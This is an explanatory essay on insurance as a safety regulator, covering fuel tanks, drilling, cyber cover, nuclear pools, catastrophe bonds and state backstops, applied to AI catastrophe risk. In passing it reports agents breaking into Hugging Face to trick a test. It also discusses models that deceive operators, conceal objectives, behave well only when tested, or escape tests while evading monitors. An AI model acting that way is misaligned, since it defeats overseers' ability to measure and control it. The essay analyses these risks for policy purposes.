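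Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argued in 2022 that insurers often fail to make their customers safer. Buying insurance makes people less careful, a problem known as moral hazard, so an insurer that inspects its customers may only be offsetting the carelessness its own policy caused. Trout lists several studies that support the critics. Insurers of company directors often did little to prevent corporate misconduct. Insurers that covered discrimination claims mostly taught employers how to avoid being sued, and did less to make their workplaces fairer. Another study found strong evidence of moral hazard among insured drivers.

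### Weighing prevention against moral hazard

Trout's test is whether insurance leaves people safer than they would have been without it. Suppose accidents at an uninsured chemical plant cause an average of $10 million of harm a year. The owner buys insurance at a flat price and becomes less careful, and the harm rises to $13 million. The insurer then inspects the plant regularly, and the harm falls to $8 million. Insurance has a net regulatory effect here because the harm is $2 million lower than it was without insurance. If the inspections had reduced the harm only to $11 million, they would still have prevented $2 million of harm, but the plant would be more dangerous than before it was insured.

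Insurance can make an industry safer only if uninsured owners were taking too little care to begin with. An owner may have too few assets to pay damages in full, be too optimistic about rare disasters, or be unwilling to pay for research that competitors would copy. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) gives the example of a homeowner who could make a house fire-resistant. The neighbours would benefit but would not pay for the work. An insurer that covers the whole street gains from every house that does not catch fire, so it has more reason to pay for prevention than any one homeowner.

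Trout expects insurers to do the most good in preventing rare, large accidents that harm outsiders. He expects less for small product accidents, because customers already put pressure on the seller. But insurers often fail to take the opportunity, and he identifies several conditions that make them more likely to:

- The customers own the insurer. In a *mutual*, as this arrangement is called, fewer accidents mean lower costs for the owners themselves. Nearly all the best-known successes involve mutuals.
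- The insurer specialises in one industry. American nuclear insurers, for example, employ engineers who inspect power plants.
- The insurer has a few large customers. Insurance insiders told Trout that policies above about $100 million get far more attention than smaller ones.
- The insurer has few competitors. If one insurer pays to make a customer safer, a rival can offer that customer a lower price without having paid for the work.
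- The law imposes strict liability. Under negligence, a company can escape paying by hiding evidence or by doing only what the rest of its industry does, so its insurer may get more for its money from lawyers than from engineers.

Trout cites workers' compensation, which made American employers pay for injuries at work whether or not they had been careless. States introduced it in the 1910s, and insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories. Injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. But that period began more than a decade after the change in the law, so newer machinery may explain part of the fall.

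Frontier AI meets only some of these conditions. A handful of companies train the most capable models, so they could form a mutual or share one specialist insurer. But today's AI insurers compete to sell modest policies to many smaller companies, and most claims over harm to outsiders would still require proof of negligence. Trout now works for the AI insurance company AIUC, which gives him an interest in the question, but he finished the research before he joined, and AIUC did not pay for it.

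### Leaking fuel tanks

The most detailed measurements come from underground fuel tanks, most of them at petrol stations. Steel tanks can rust and leak, and the fuel can contaminate drinking water. Cleaning up a serious leak can cost more than a small station will ever earn. In the late 1980s, the US government therefore began requiring owners to have at least $1 million of cover for each leak.

Michigan, Illinois and Indiana each created a public fund that paid for clean-up and charged every tank owner the same small fee, regardless of how likely the tank was to leak. Such fees were typically about $100 per tank per year. By the mid-1990s, Michigan's fund was insolvent. The state closed it to new claims, and from July 1995 owners had to buy private insurance. Illinois and Indiana kept their funds.

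*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) used this difference to test whether insurers' prices prevent leaks. Zurich, a large insurer, charged as little as $185 a year for a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. A double-walled tank cost about $3,000 more to buy than a single-walled one, but saved its owner more than $5,300 in premiums over 30 years, in present-day value. Zurich also raised the premium by 10% to 20% after a leak. Another insurer refused to cover an unprotected steel system from 1975 at any price.

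The data covered about 236,000 tanks. The table gives the average number of leaks reported each year per 100 sites, including closed ones.

| State | Cover after mid-1995 | 1990–1994 | 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Private insurance | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois | Public fund | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana | Public fund | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Leaks became rarer in all three states, partly because federal rules gave owners until 1998 to protect their old tanks from rust. But the yearly rate fell further in Michigan than in Illinois, by an extra 1.53 leaks per 100 sites. Over eight years and about 26,000 sites, that is roughly 3,200 fewer leaks. At $125,000 per clean-up, Michigan saved about $400 million.

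Yin and colleagues found that Michigan had not closed a larger share of its petrol stations than Illinois. The share of sites still operating fell by 56 percentage points in Michigan and 57 in Illinois. Among sites that stayed open, the leak rate fell from 8.81 to 5.78 in Michigan and from 5.74 to 4.48 in Illinois. Owners in Michigan had either made their tanks safer or closed the ones most likely to leak.

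The estimate of 3,200 may be too high. Michigan started with the most leaks, so it had more room to improve. If its rate had fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, it would have reached about 3.5, and private insurance would have prevented about 2,000 leaks. Only one state switched, so the estimate would also include the effect of anything else that changed in Michigan at about the same time.

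The study also compares two kinds of cover. In terms of the chemical plant example, it measures the fall from $13 million to $8 million, but insurance has a net regulatory effect only if harm falls below $10 million. Many station owners could not have paid for a serious leak, so insurance probably passed that test too. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, argue that small firms escape fines by going bankrupt and ignore orders to manage their risks, and that insurance can work where both fail.

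Like the petrol stations, some AI companies could cause more harm to outsiders than they could pay for. But an insurer could judge a tank largely by its age and material, and any owner could buy a better one. Leaks were also hard to hide. Owners had to have leak detectors, inspectors visited, buyers tested the soil before buying a site, and owners faced a penalty of $11,000 a day for failing to report a suspected leak.

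The closest equivalent in AI is an agent design that strangers can exploit with hidden instructions. An insurer can see this flaw, and the company can fix it by removing one of the agent's abilities. A model that has learned to deceive its operators is a much harder case, because there may be no proven fix for the company to buy, and the insurer may have nothing to measure if the model behaves well whenever someone tests it.

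### Oil wells and polluting subsidiaries

A 2001 Texas law provides a more direct test of what happens when companies must insure against accidents they cannot pay for. It required oil and gas drillers to buy private cover for damage beyond their own assets. According to the American Economic Association, insurers based the premium on a driller's safety record and its ability to pay for environmental damage. A small company that had relied on bankruptcy to limit its losses now had to pay for its risks in advance.

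Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, tracked the results in Texas's administrative records. Small companies caused substantially less environmental damage than before and produced less oil and gas. Larger companies with better environmental records took over most of the lost production. Some expensive drilling, whose costs to society may have exceeded its benefits, stopped altogether.

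Part of the improvement therefore came from moving business to safer companies, and part from making risky companies more careful. A similar rule for AI would probably favour the largest developers, because they can most easily afford the cover. The larger drillers in Texas had better records, but nobody has shown that larger AI developers do. OpenAI is one of the largest, and its agents broke into Hugging Face.

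The Texas rule did little about the total cost of abandoned wells. A company with 100 or more wells must provide a $250,000 bond, under which an insurer pays the state if the company leaves its wells unplugged. That is $2,500 per well for a company with 100 wells, while plugging and cleaning up a typical abandoned well costs $20,000 to $40,000, according to the Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift*. ProPublica reported that Texas held $565 million in bonds, about 1.5% of the $37.9 billion it might need.

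A company with plenty of money may also be able to avoid the cost of plugging its old wells by selling them to a financially weaker one, which might then go bankrupt before plugging them. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman have studied whether wells are sold for this reason or because smaller firms can run them more cheaply (NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*).

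*The Limits of Limited Liability*, a 2021 paper by Pat Akey and Ian Appel, examines a 1998 Supreme Court decision, *United States v. Bestfoods*, that gave some parent companies more protection from the cost of cleaning up their subsidiaries' pollution. Toxic emissions from the affected subsidiaries rose by 5% to 9% compared with others. These subsidiaries appeared to have invested less in equipment that reduces pollution, and did not seem to be producing more goods. No insurer was involved, so the study measures the problem that compulsory insurance is meant to correct. An AI developer's subsidiaries could have the same reason to spend less on safety.

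### Pollution insurance in China

Studies of pollution insurance in China have had conflicting results. Trout cites Chen and colleagues (2022) as evidence that insurance made firms' environmental performance worse. Shi and colleagues (2023) found at best a weak improvement.

Trout's explanation is that these policies mainly concerned frequent, minor pollution. He finds better results for large accidents such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks, where one claim can cost an insurer enough to make inspections worthwhile. This fits his theory, but the industries and countries also differ, so accident size may not explain the better results.

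The effect of insurance on safety is hard to measure when companies choose whether to buy it. Yin and colleagues describe a study of banks in Kansas, where members of a state deposit insurance scheme failed more often than other banks. Insurance may have made the members reckless, or reckless banks may have been keener to join. The tank study avoided this problem because every owner in Michigan had to switch. Voluntary AI insurance does not avoid it. If companies certified under AIUC-1 have fewer accidents, the reason may be that careful companies were more willing to seek certification.

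### Cyber insurance

Insurance against computer attacks is the closest precedent for AI, and the least encouraging. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) argues that cyber insurers tried for more than two decades to reduce their customers' risk and largely failed.

One reason was that insurers lacked data on attacks. American states required companies to report thefts of personal data, but companies could keep most other attacks secret, and they usually did. Most early policies therefore covered only data breaches. Insurers later built up their own records of claims, but attackers changed their methods. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, caused a surge of claims in 2019 and 2020 that insurers had not expected, and insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

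Insurers also struggled to tell which customers were secure. Most relied on long questionnaires, which might ask whether a company encrypts its data but not whether it has set up the encryption properly. More thorough checks might have annoyed customers and sent them to a competitor. Insurers therefore set most premiums by a company's revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security often paid the same as before.

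Even an accurate discount might not have changed much. By Trout's figures, a typical cyber policy costs 0.05% to 0.5% of its coverage limit, so a company with $10 million of cover would pay $5,000 to $50,000 a year. A 20% discount would save it at most $10,000, which would not pay for a serious security programme. Cyber insurers have more influence when they refuse to cover a company until it makes a particular change.

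To make their clients safer, insurers need to know which changes work. Schwarcz and Wolff found that insurers often lack good evidence, because their claims files do not always record which safeguards the victim of a cyberattack had. Lawyers are partly responsible. Insurers supply lawyers to manage the investigation of an attack, and those lawyers may not want anyone to write down a weakness that a claimant could later use in court. According to Trout, some have stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the company that was attacked. Withholding the findings can reduce what the insurer has to pay, but it can also make the next attack more likely.

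Insurance can also encourage attackers. In *The Dark Side of Insurance*, Avraham and Porat argue that insurers' ransom payments fund more frequent and more sophisticated attacks. The extra attacks lead more companies to buy insurance, so insurers profit from a problem their payments have made worse. Other scholars dispute that insurers do this deliberately, but ransoms can fund further attacks whatever insurers intend.

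Trout thinks the industry has started to learn. Some insurers now scan their customers' systems continuously for weaknesses, with help from the cloud companies that host those systems, so they depend less on an annual questionnaire. Insurers have also agreed on some basic requirements, including software that watches individual computers for signs of an attack and *multi-factor authentication*, which asks for a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, as well as a password.

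These are real product requirements, and they rebut the claim that cyber insurers never know what to ask for. But Trout does not show whether they have reduced claims, because it gives no claims figures for companies before and after they met the new conditions. A convincing test would resemble the tank study, comparing the number of successful attacks on companies whose insurers began to demand multi-factor authentication with the number on similar companies whose insurers did not.

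Trout assesses the insurers' finances by their *loss ratio*, the share of premiums they pay out in claims, and says insurers usually aim for 40% to 60%. In 2017 the NotPetya attack caused about $3 billion of insured losses, but American cyber insurers' loss ratio that year was only 32.4%. Losses rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, and the ratio later returned to its earlier level. He concludes that insurers have priced the total risk fairly well.

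A healthy loss ratio shows that insurers are charging enough, but their customers may be no safer. If attacks double and premiums double with them, the ratio stays the same. After ransomware claims surged, higher premiums restored insurers' profits whether or not attacks became rarer. Trout attributes the surge largely to the pandemic, when companies moved staff to remote work before they could secure it. Schwarcz and Wolff date the first unexpected claims to 2019, so the pandemic cannot explain all of it.

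Trout accepts that pricing the total risk well is little evidence that insurers price each company's risk well. But he argues that crude premiums can still help. If an insurer charges an AI developer according to how widely it deploys its systems, the developer has a reason to deploy fewer of them, even if it gets no discount for making each one safer. That could slow a race to release products, but it would give the developer no reason to choose a safer training method.

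AI shares most of the features that made cyber risk difficult. The technology changes quickly, companies can keep many incidents private, and many customers depend on the same few suppliers. AI is harder in some ways. Schwarcz and Wolff point out that if a criminal uses an AI tool to find a security flaw and write the attack, neither the victim nor the insurer may learn that AI was involved. There is also little agreement on how to make AI systems safe, beyond general ideas such as audits and testing. Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to do better with self-driving cars, because crashes are visible and frequent enough to track.

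Both sides want disclosure rules. Schwarcz and Wolff want governments to require companies to report incidents and safeguards, so that insurers and regulators can learn what works. Trout would combine disclosure rules with liability for catastrophes that does not require proof of negligence, because both would make lawyers less useful to insurers.

They disagree mainly about whether insurers can learn enough about AI to be useful. Trout argues that AI is easier to study than nuclear power was when insurers first covered it, because an insurer can cheaply test a working AI system by attacking it. He also expects fewer intelligent opponents than in cyber insurance, "at least where AI systems aren't scheming against their creators". That exception covers some of the most serious risks. The most common motive in the Hugging Face attack was to trick a test. An insurer that based its premiums on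 such a test could charge less for the model that was best at cheating.

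## Insuring AI catastrophes: mandates, pools, bonds and state backing

Ordinary insurance policies would give an AI company almost no cover for a catastrophe. According to Trout, existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. If criminals used an AI agent to black out a region, the insurer could use the infrastructure exclusion to refuse payment. If a foreign government was behind the attack, the war exclusion might also apply.

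Policies also limit what the insurer pays for each claim. Trout's example is a technology company with a per-claim limit of $5 million. A data breach affects 100,000 of its customers, who file 50 lawsuits. The insurer pays at most $5 million for all 50, because they arise from the same breach.

The largest policies Trout found, for airlines and nuclear operators, are in the low billions of dollars. A company with several of them might have $20 billion in coverage. American property and casualty insurers together have a surplus of about $1.1 trillion, which backs every home, car and business they cover. A single AI catastrophe costing $1 trillion would use up nearly all of it.

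Insurers are also wary of losses that happen together. An insurer that covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $10 million loss, expects to pay $100 million a year. If the losses are independent, it will pay more than twice that in fewer than one year in 500. But if all the companies depend on the same AI model, and it fails for all of them at once, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. The average is the same, but the insurer needs far more capital to survive the bad year. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times, in *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*, that insurers cannot afford a mistake by an AI provider that becomes a "systemic, correlated, aggregated risk".

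Anthropic gave investors a similar warning in its stock market listing prospectus, published on 26 October 2026. It said that any single insurer, and possibly the whole industry, may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Zeballos-Roig (2026), in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, reported that the company's current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage". The warning about insurers' capacity is consistent with Trout's figures, but it is weak evidence that a catastrophe is likely, because companies list remote dangers in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits.

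Anthropic has also promised some uncapped *indemnities*, which are payments to cover another party's losses (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). The company mostly insures itself against large losses. By Mowshowitz's (2026) calculation in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, it has about $131 billion on hand, more than six times the most that commercial insurers would cover. But it has also committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing, so after a catastrophe the victims might have to compete with its suppliers for the money.

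Less is public about OpenAI. CSIS cites $300 million of cover, but one person familiar with the policy told the Financial Times that the figure was much lower. The newspaper also reported in 2025 that OpenAI had discussed setting aside investors' money for claims and forming a *captive*, an insurance company that it would own.

### The nuclear model

The American nuclear industry faced a similar gap in the 1950s. Insurers would not cover the worst reactor accident, and companies were unwilling to build reactors without cover. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which now spreads the cost of an accident at a large power reactor over three layers.

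| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| The plant's own policy | American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), a pool of insurance companies | $500 million per site |
| Charges after the accident | The owners of all the country's large reactors, about 95 of them | Up to about $166 million per reactor, or $15.8 billion in total |
| Losses above about $16 billion | Nobody, unless Congress votes to pay | Whatever Congress decides |

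The government originally provided the second layer, promising $500 million in 1957 on top of the $60 million of cover that private insurers offered. In 1975 Congress replaced that promise with the charge on reactor owners. Each owner pays no more than about $25 million per reactor a year, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years.

The Act channels the cost of an accident to the operator, whose insurance pays even if a manufacturer's faulty valve was the cause. Victims know where to claim, and insurers do not have to hold capital against the same accident under several policies. In a serious enough accident, the operator also gives up its main legal defences, so victims do not have to prove carelessness. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission must first declare that the accident qualifies, which it declined to do after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979,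 the worst accident at an American nuclear power plant.

ANI bases its prices on an engineering model because there have been too few catastrophes to base them on past losses. The model breaks an accident into steps and estimates the chance of each. If a pump fails in one year out of 100, its backup fails one time in 50 when needed, and the containment then fails one time in 200, the yearly chance of a release is one in a million. ANI's engineers inspect the plants regularly and share their reports and recommendations with the owners. ANI also gives each plant an engineering rating and charges safer plants lower premiums.

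After the Three Mile Island accident, nuclear plant owners founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants and spreads good practice. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual that insures the plants, requires its members to join INPO. When one utility ignored INPO's warnings, INPO took them to the utility's board and to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the utility fired its chief executive and chief operating officer. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) cites this as evidence that an industry's insurers and its own inspectors can police it effectively.

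It is hard to tell how much insurers contributed to the nuclear industry's safety record, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also keeps inspectors at every plant and can shut plants down. Insurers had been covering reactors for two decades before Three Mile Island, and plant owners set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) only after the accident. Utilities also had little to lose by sharing safety advice because most had a local monopoly, whereas AI developers compete for customers.

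Reactor owners have another reason for caution that AI developers lack, because a nuclear accident destroys their own very expensive asset. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs over Three Mile Island, but the owner lost a reactor and faced a clean-up that cost about $1 billion. An AI developer still has its model after the model escapes and attacks somebody else's computers.

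### Applying it to AI

In his 2024 paper, Trout proposes a similar law for what he calls Critical AI Occurrences, events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Legislators could define them by the amount of damage, the kind of technical failure, the involvement of weapons of mass destruction or the damage to critical infrastructure. Only the developer would be liable, without proof of carelessness and up to a legal cap. Developers would have to insure against this liability.

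Making only the developer liable reduces lawsuits and lets insurers concentrate their capital in one policy. Trout also argues that developers are usually best placed to prevent harm, and more so as systems act more independently. But the rule would create moral hazard among the companies that use AI. For example, a power company that gave an AI agent control of its equipment without basic safeguards would pay nothing to the people it left without electricity.

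The cap is the most controversial part of the nuclear law. Critics call it a subsidy, because owners do not pay to insure harm above it. In 2016, the Japanese government estimated the cost of the Fukushima accident at ¥21.5 trillion, roughly $190 billion. If an American accident cost as much, about $174 billion would fall on victims or taxpayers. That free cover is worth $174,000 per reactor per year if the yearly chance of such an accident is one in a million, and $17.4 million if it is one in 10,000. In 2008, the Congressional Budget Office put the subsidy at less than 1% of the cost of electricity from a new plant, but any such estimate depends on the disputed probability of an accident.

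Trout replies that liability always has a limit, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. If a law sets the cap well above that amount and requires insurance up to the cap, victims get more than they would without the law. This defence works only if the cap is higher than the developer's assets. In the earlier example of a $1 trillion risk, a developer with $100 billion to lose leaves a 0.1% chance of catastrophe. If a new law capped its liability at $20 billion, the developer would have less reason to take care and would leave a 0.5% chance.

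Trout doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers more careful. He thinks it would mainly lead them to build less, because they can do only so much to prevent rare disasters. That may be true if developers run out of safety measures. In the earlier example they do not, and a $200 billion cap leaves a 0.05% chance of catastrophe, five times the best level.

A $200 billion cap would also be ten times what commercial insurers will cover. The nuclear industry raises most of its $16 billion by charging the operators of about 95 reactors. Five frontier developers would have to pay about $3 billion each to raise the same amount, and $40 billion each to raise $200 billion. A few could pay that today, but perhaps not after a catastrophe had made investors lose confidence in the whole industry.

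Pricing the risk would be harder too. An engineer can estimate the chance of an accident by multiplying the failure rates of a pump, its backup and the containment, because a broken pump does not make the backup more likely to fail. An AI model escapes from a test only if it tries to, the test environment has a weakness, and the monitors miss the attempt. These three are not independent, because a capable model could look for the weakness and hide from the monitors. Multiplying their separate probabilities could greatly understate the risk.

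### Two kinds of mandate

Some developers might never buy catastrophe cover voluntarily, either because they expect the government to rescue them or because they have too few assets for the cover to be worth its price. Trout adds the problem of the *winner's curse*, in which the companies that most underestimate the danger will spend the most on racing ahead, and so are likely to become the leaders. Compulsory insurance would make them pay a yearly premium based on someone else's estimate of the risk.

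In his 2025 paper, Trout compares two kinds of mandate and calls the worse one "broad, shallow and permissive". Such a law might require thousands of AI companies to carry modest cover for all sorts of harm, from any insurer they liked. It would meet few of the conditions under which he thinks insurers prevent accidents, because the policies would be small, many insurers would compete to sell them, and much of the cover would be for product accidents.

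The better mandate is "narrow, deep and restrictive". It would apply to a few major developers and cover the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. It would encourage those developers to form one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual they own jointly. That arrangement would meet all his conditions except strict liability, which legislators would have to add.

The law would also ban *pure captives*, which insure only the company that owns them. If OpenAI paid premiums to its own captive, the money would stay in the group and no outsider would have to inspect anything. A captive with $1 billion could issue a $20 billion policy but could not pay a claim of that size.

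Developers that jointly own an insurer face some moral hazard. Suppose five developers share their losses equally through a mutual, and one of them could spend $50 million to remove a 1% chance of a $20 billion accident. The precaution would save the group $200 million on average, but the developer that paid for it would save only $40 million. That developer will refuse unless the mutual charges it a higher premium for going without the precaution or makes the precaution a condition of cover.

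If the law banned developers from operating without cover and only the mutual offered it, the mutual could enforce its standards by refusing to insure a developer, which would shut that developer down. Four companies would then have great power over a fifth, and might use it to keep out a new competitor. Trout suggests regulating premiums to prevent abuse of the monopoly. That would not be enough if the members abused their power over who could join, or if all five preferred weak standards.

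The largest developers already have a lot to lose, so the benefit of a mandate would have to come mainly from inspections, shared research and pressure for stricter laws. Nobody can insure against human extinction, but Trout argues that preventing insurable catastrophes would probably also reduce that risk, because many of the causes are likely to be the same.

### A catastrophe bond for AI

Investors could also provide money that insurers cannot. Insurers already cover hurricanes and earthquakes with *catastrophe bonds*, in which investors put up money in advance and lose it if the disaster happens. Daniel Reti and Gabriel Weil propose bonds for AI catastrophes in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026).

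Suppose a developer wants $100 million of cover for three years. It sets up a separate company to issue the bond. Hedge funds and other large investors buy the bond for $100 million, which the company keeps in safe assets. The developer pays the investors a yearly fee, the *coupon*. If no catastrophe happens, the investors get their $100 million back after three years. If one does, some or all of the money helps pay for the damage.

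Reti and Weil assume that investors will expect to lose 2% of their money a year on average. Because the risk is new and hard to estimate, investors will want an extra four to six times the expected loss. The coupon is therefore

*2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%*

At 12%, the developer pays investors $12 million a year on their $100 million. Assuming any covered catastrophe would take the full $100 million, the investors have a 94% chance of collecting $36 million over three years and getting their money back.

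The cover costs the developer six times the average loss. Reti and Weil think five leading developers might each pay about $10 million a year. At a coupon of 10% to 14%, that would support roughly $350 million to $500 million of cover in total. They think the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years, especially if regulators made the bonds a condition of a licence. A company with $131 billion on hand has little reason to buy such cover unless the law requires it.

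Each developer's coupon would depend partly on a Catastrophic Risk Index, an independent score of its safety practices. If the safest developer paid 10% and the riskiest 14%, the difference on $100 million of cover would be $4 million a year. Leading developers already spend hundreds of millions a year on safety research and compliance, so a $4 million discount would hardly change their plans. If the market reached $5 billion, with $1 billion of cover for each of the five developers, the difference would be $40 million a year, which could pay for a substantial safety team.

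The score also has to measure the right thing. Reti and Weil would draw on tests developed by organisations such as METR and Apollo Research. But according to Nolan, Anthropic says in its prospectus that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result", so a developer could earn a discount for a model that hid its objectives. The bonds might do more good through disclosure, because developers would have to publish information about their risks and let outsiders audit them before anyone would invest.

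A bond also needs a *trigger*, the event that makes investors lose their money. Reti and Weil discuss three kinds:

- A court awards damages against the developer. This is accurate, but victims may wait years for payment.
- A measurable event happens, such as an AI system gaining control of more than a set amount of resources without permission. This is faster, but the event may turn out to be harmless, or a real catastrophe may not meet the definition.
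- Losses from AI across the whole industry pass a set total. Nobody then has to prove which company was responsible, but a careless developer shares the cost with careful ones.

They suggest combining the first two. A measurable failure would move the money into *escrow*, where neither side can use it, and victims would receive it once a court found the developer liable. If the developer disputed its liability, the money could stay there for years while victims tried to win their case. This arrangement would protect investors from false alarms better than it would help victims who needed money quickly.

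Even a bond that does not depend on a court can pay slowly. The World Bank issued pandemic bonds in 2017 to help poor countries respond to outbreaks. The conditions for a coronavirus payout were not met until April 2020, more than a month after the World Health Organization had declared a pandemic. The bonds then paid out about $196 million. A bond for AI catastrophes could have a further problem, because much of the evidence needed to trigger it would be in the developer's own logs.

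Another difficulty for investors is that an AI catastrophe would probably also cause technology shares to fall, so anyone holding both the shares and AI catastrophe bonds would lose money on both at once. Hurricane bonds mostly avoid this problem. Reti and Weil suggest that some investors could bet against technology shares while collecting the bonds' coupon.

They also think the market would provide useful information. If nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, the risk might be higher than developers or regulators had assumed, or investors might not understand the risk or trust the trigger. The price also could not show how bad a catastrophe might be, because investors who had put up $100 million would lose the same amount in a $1 billion disaster as in a $10 trillion one.

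### The government as insurer

*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a GovAI report, lists a mutual insurer, catastrophe bonds, special liability rules and government support as possible ways to cover the worst AI risks, such as AI-assisted weapons of mass destruction, the collapse of critical infrastructure and loss of control over an AI system. A country could combine several of these options. But if a catastrophe caused $200 billion in losses, and private insurers covered $20 billion and bonds another $5 billion, the government would still have to pay the remaining $175 billion. The price the government charges for its backing therefore matters more than the details of the private coverage.

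The US government already backs terrorism insurance without charging insurers in advance. Insurers began to exclude terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act. The act requires insurers to offer terrorism cover. After a large enough attack, the government pays 80% of each insurer's losses above a deductible of 20% of its relevant premiums from the previous year. An insurer with $1 billion in relevant premiums and $1.2 billion in losses would pay $400 million, and the government would pay $800 million. The government can later recover some of its spending through a surcharge on policies.

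CSIS proposes a federal backstop for AI losses that are too large and too closely linked for private insurers. It mentions both the terrorism programme and Price-Anderson, the nuclear law, as models. Price-Anderson now makes reactor owners pay for one another's accidents, and a similar rule for AI would give developers more reason to watch their rivals. The terrorism programme uses public money first. If AI losses were covered that way, taxpayers would bear most of a large loss, so insurers would have less reason to inspect their customers.

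CSIS wants Congress to prepare the backstop now but introduce it in stages. Its incident database would come first, and governments would license independent organisations to check companies' safety claims. This order makes sense, since a backstop introduced before the checks would protect careless companies as much as careful ones. But a record of small incidents will not show how likely a catastrophe is. CSIS's main aim is also to speed up AI adoption, and cheap government cover could increase the total risk if it led companies to deploy more dangerous systems.

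Trout proposes that the government charge every developer a fee equal to its expected uninsurable harm and promise to compensate victims. A developer that reduced its risk would pay less. In the earlier example of a $1 trillion risk, a developer that took no precautions would pay $10 billion. Spending $460 million on safety would cut its fee to $100 million, so it would have good reason to spend the money even if it could never have paid for the catastrophe.

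Some of the fees would support safety research through *quadratic funding*, in which the government tops up private donations. The total a project receives is the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. If five developers each gave $1 million to a project, the government would add $20 million, bringing the total to $25 million. If one developer gave $5 million alone, the government would add nothing. The rule favours research that several developers find useful, which each might otherwise leave the others to fund. Developers could abuse it by agreeing to donate to one another's favourite projects.

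The government would set the fees by surveying experts, including the developers. To encourage honest answers, Trout would use a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an estimate and also predicts what the others will answer. An answer earns a high score if it is more common than the group predicted. For example, if 30% of experts put a risk at one in 1,000 but the group had expected only 15% to do so, those experts would score well. The method relies on people's tendency to overestimate how many others share their opinion. Someone who believes an unusual answer is therefore more likely than others to expect it to be common, and scores best on average by giving it.

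The survey method rewards honesty, but honest experts can all be wrong. Developers also know the most about their own systems, and a lower fee could save them far more than a good survey score would earn them. If a few of them agreed to give low estimates, the method might reward them for it.

In the earlier example, an estimate that is too low costs society more than one that is too high. If the experts' estimates are always ten times too low, the developer behaves as if it had only $100 billion to lose, and the total cost to society is $1.23 billion, compared with $560 million at the best level. If the estimates are ten times too high, the developer spends about $690 million, and the total cost is about $700 million. A government that did not know the true risk would therefore do better to set the fee too high than too low, unless the fee were so high that it stopped developers from building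 useful systems.

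## What government and corporate buyers demand

A large customer can get a safety feature by refusing to buy a product without it. The vendor develops the feature to win the contract and may then include it in what it sells to everyone else, which benefits smaller customers that could not have insisted on it themselves.

Whether a feature that one buyer requires spreads to other buyers' products depends partly on what it costs to copy. Suppose a carmaker sells a million cars a year, 10,000 of them to the government, and the government requires a safety part that costs $20 per car. Fitting the part to the other 990,000 cars would cost $19.8 million. The carmaker will fit it to every car only if making a separate government version would cost more than that, or if other buyers will pay for the part.

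An AI developer that retrains a model for one customer can give the improved model to all of them at almost no extra cost. It can also keep a separate version for that customer, or turn on a filter only for that account. A demand that changes how a developer trains its main model is therefore more likely to help other people than a demand about one customer's settings.

### Seat belts and airbags

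The US government has bought cars this way since the 1960s. In August 1964 Congress passed *Public Law 88-515* (1964), which required passenger vehicles for federal use to meet safety standards. The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, wrote the standards and published them in the Federal Supply Service's *Standard safety devices for automotive vehicles* (1965). They took effect in September 1966.

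The law probably did little to put front seat belts in American cars, because carmakers had already started. All cars had come with belt anchorages since the 1962 model year. In February 1963, Automotive Fleet's *Hotline News* (1963) reported that the industry was considering belts in every new car from 1964. Ford had reportedly proposed the plan, and some competitors thought Ford wanted to offset bad publicity from its motor racing.

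The timing fits rear seat belts better. Six months after Congress acted, Chrysler was about to make them standard, and Ford and American Motors had announced them for all their 1966 models (Lewis, 1965, *Report From the Editor*). GSA's standard had not yet taken effect, but carmakers knew it was coming. The belts added $15 to $23 to a car's price, and customers could order a car without them.

Federal purchasing standards also gave legislators a model for regulation. In 1966, Congress ordered safety standards for all new cars and told the regulator to base the first ones on existing standards, which included those GSA had set for federal purchases.

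GSA then seems to have stopped asking for more than the law required. In 1970 the NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents, urged GSA to "again undertake" advanced standards for government cars. Money was one difficulty. In 1968 the agency was short of bids, and its purchasing chief told a Senate subcommittee that the main problem was a $1,500 legal limit on the price of a sedan (Walberg, 1968).

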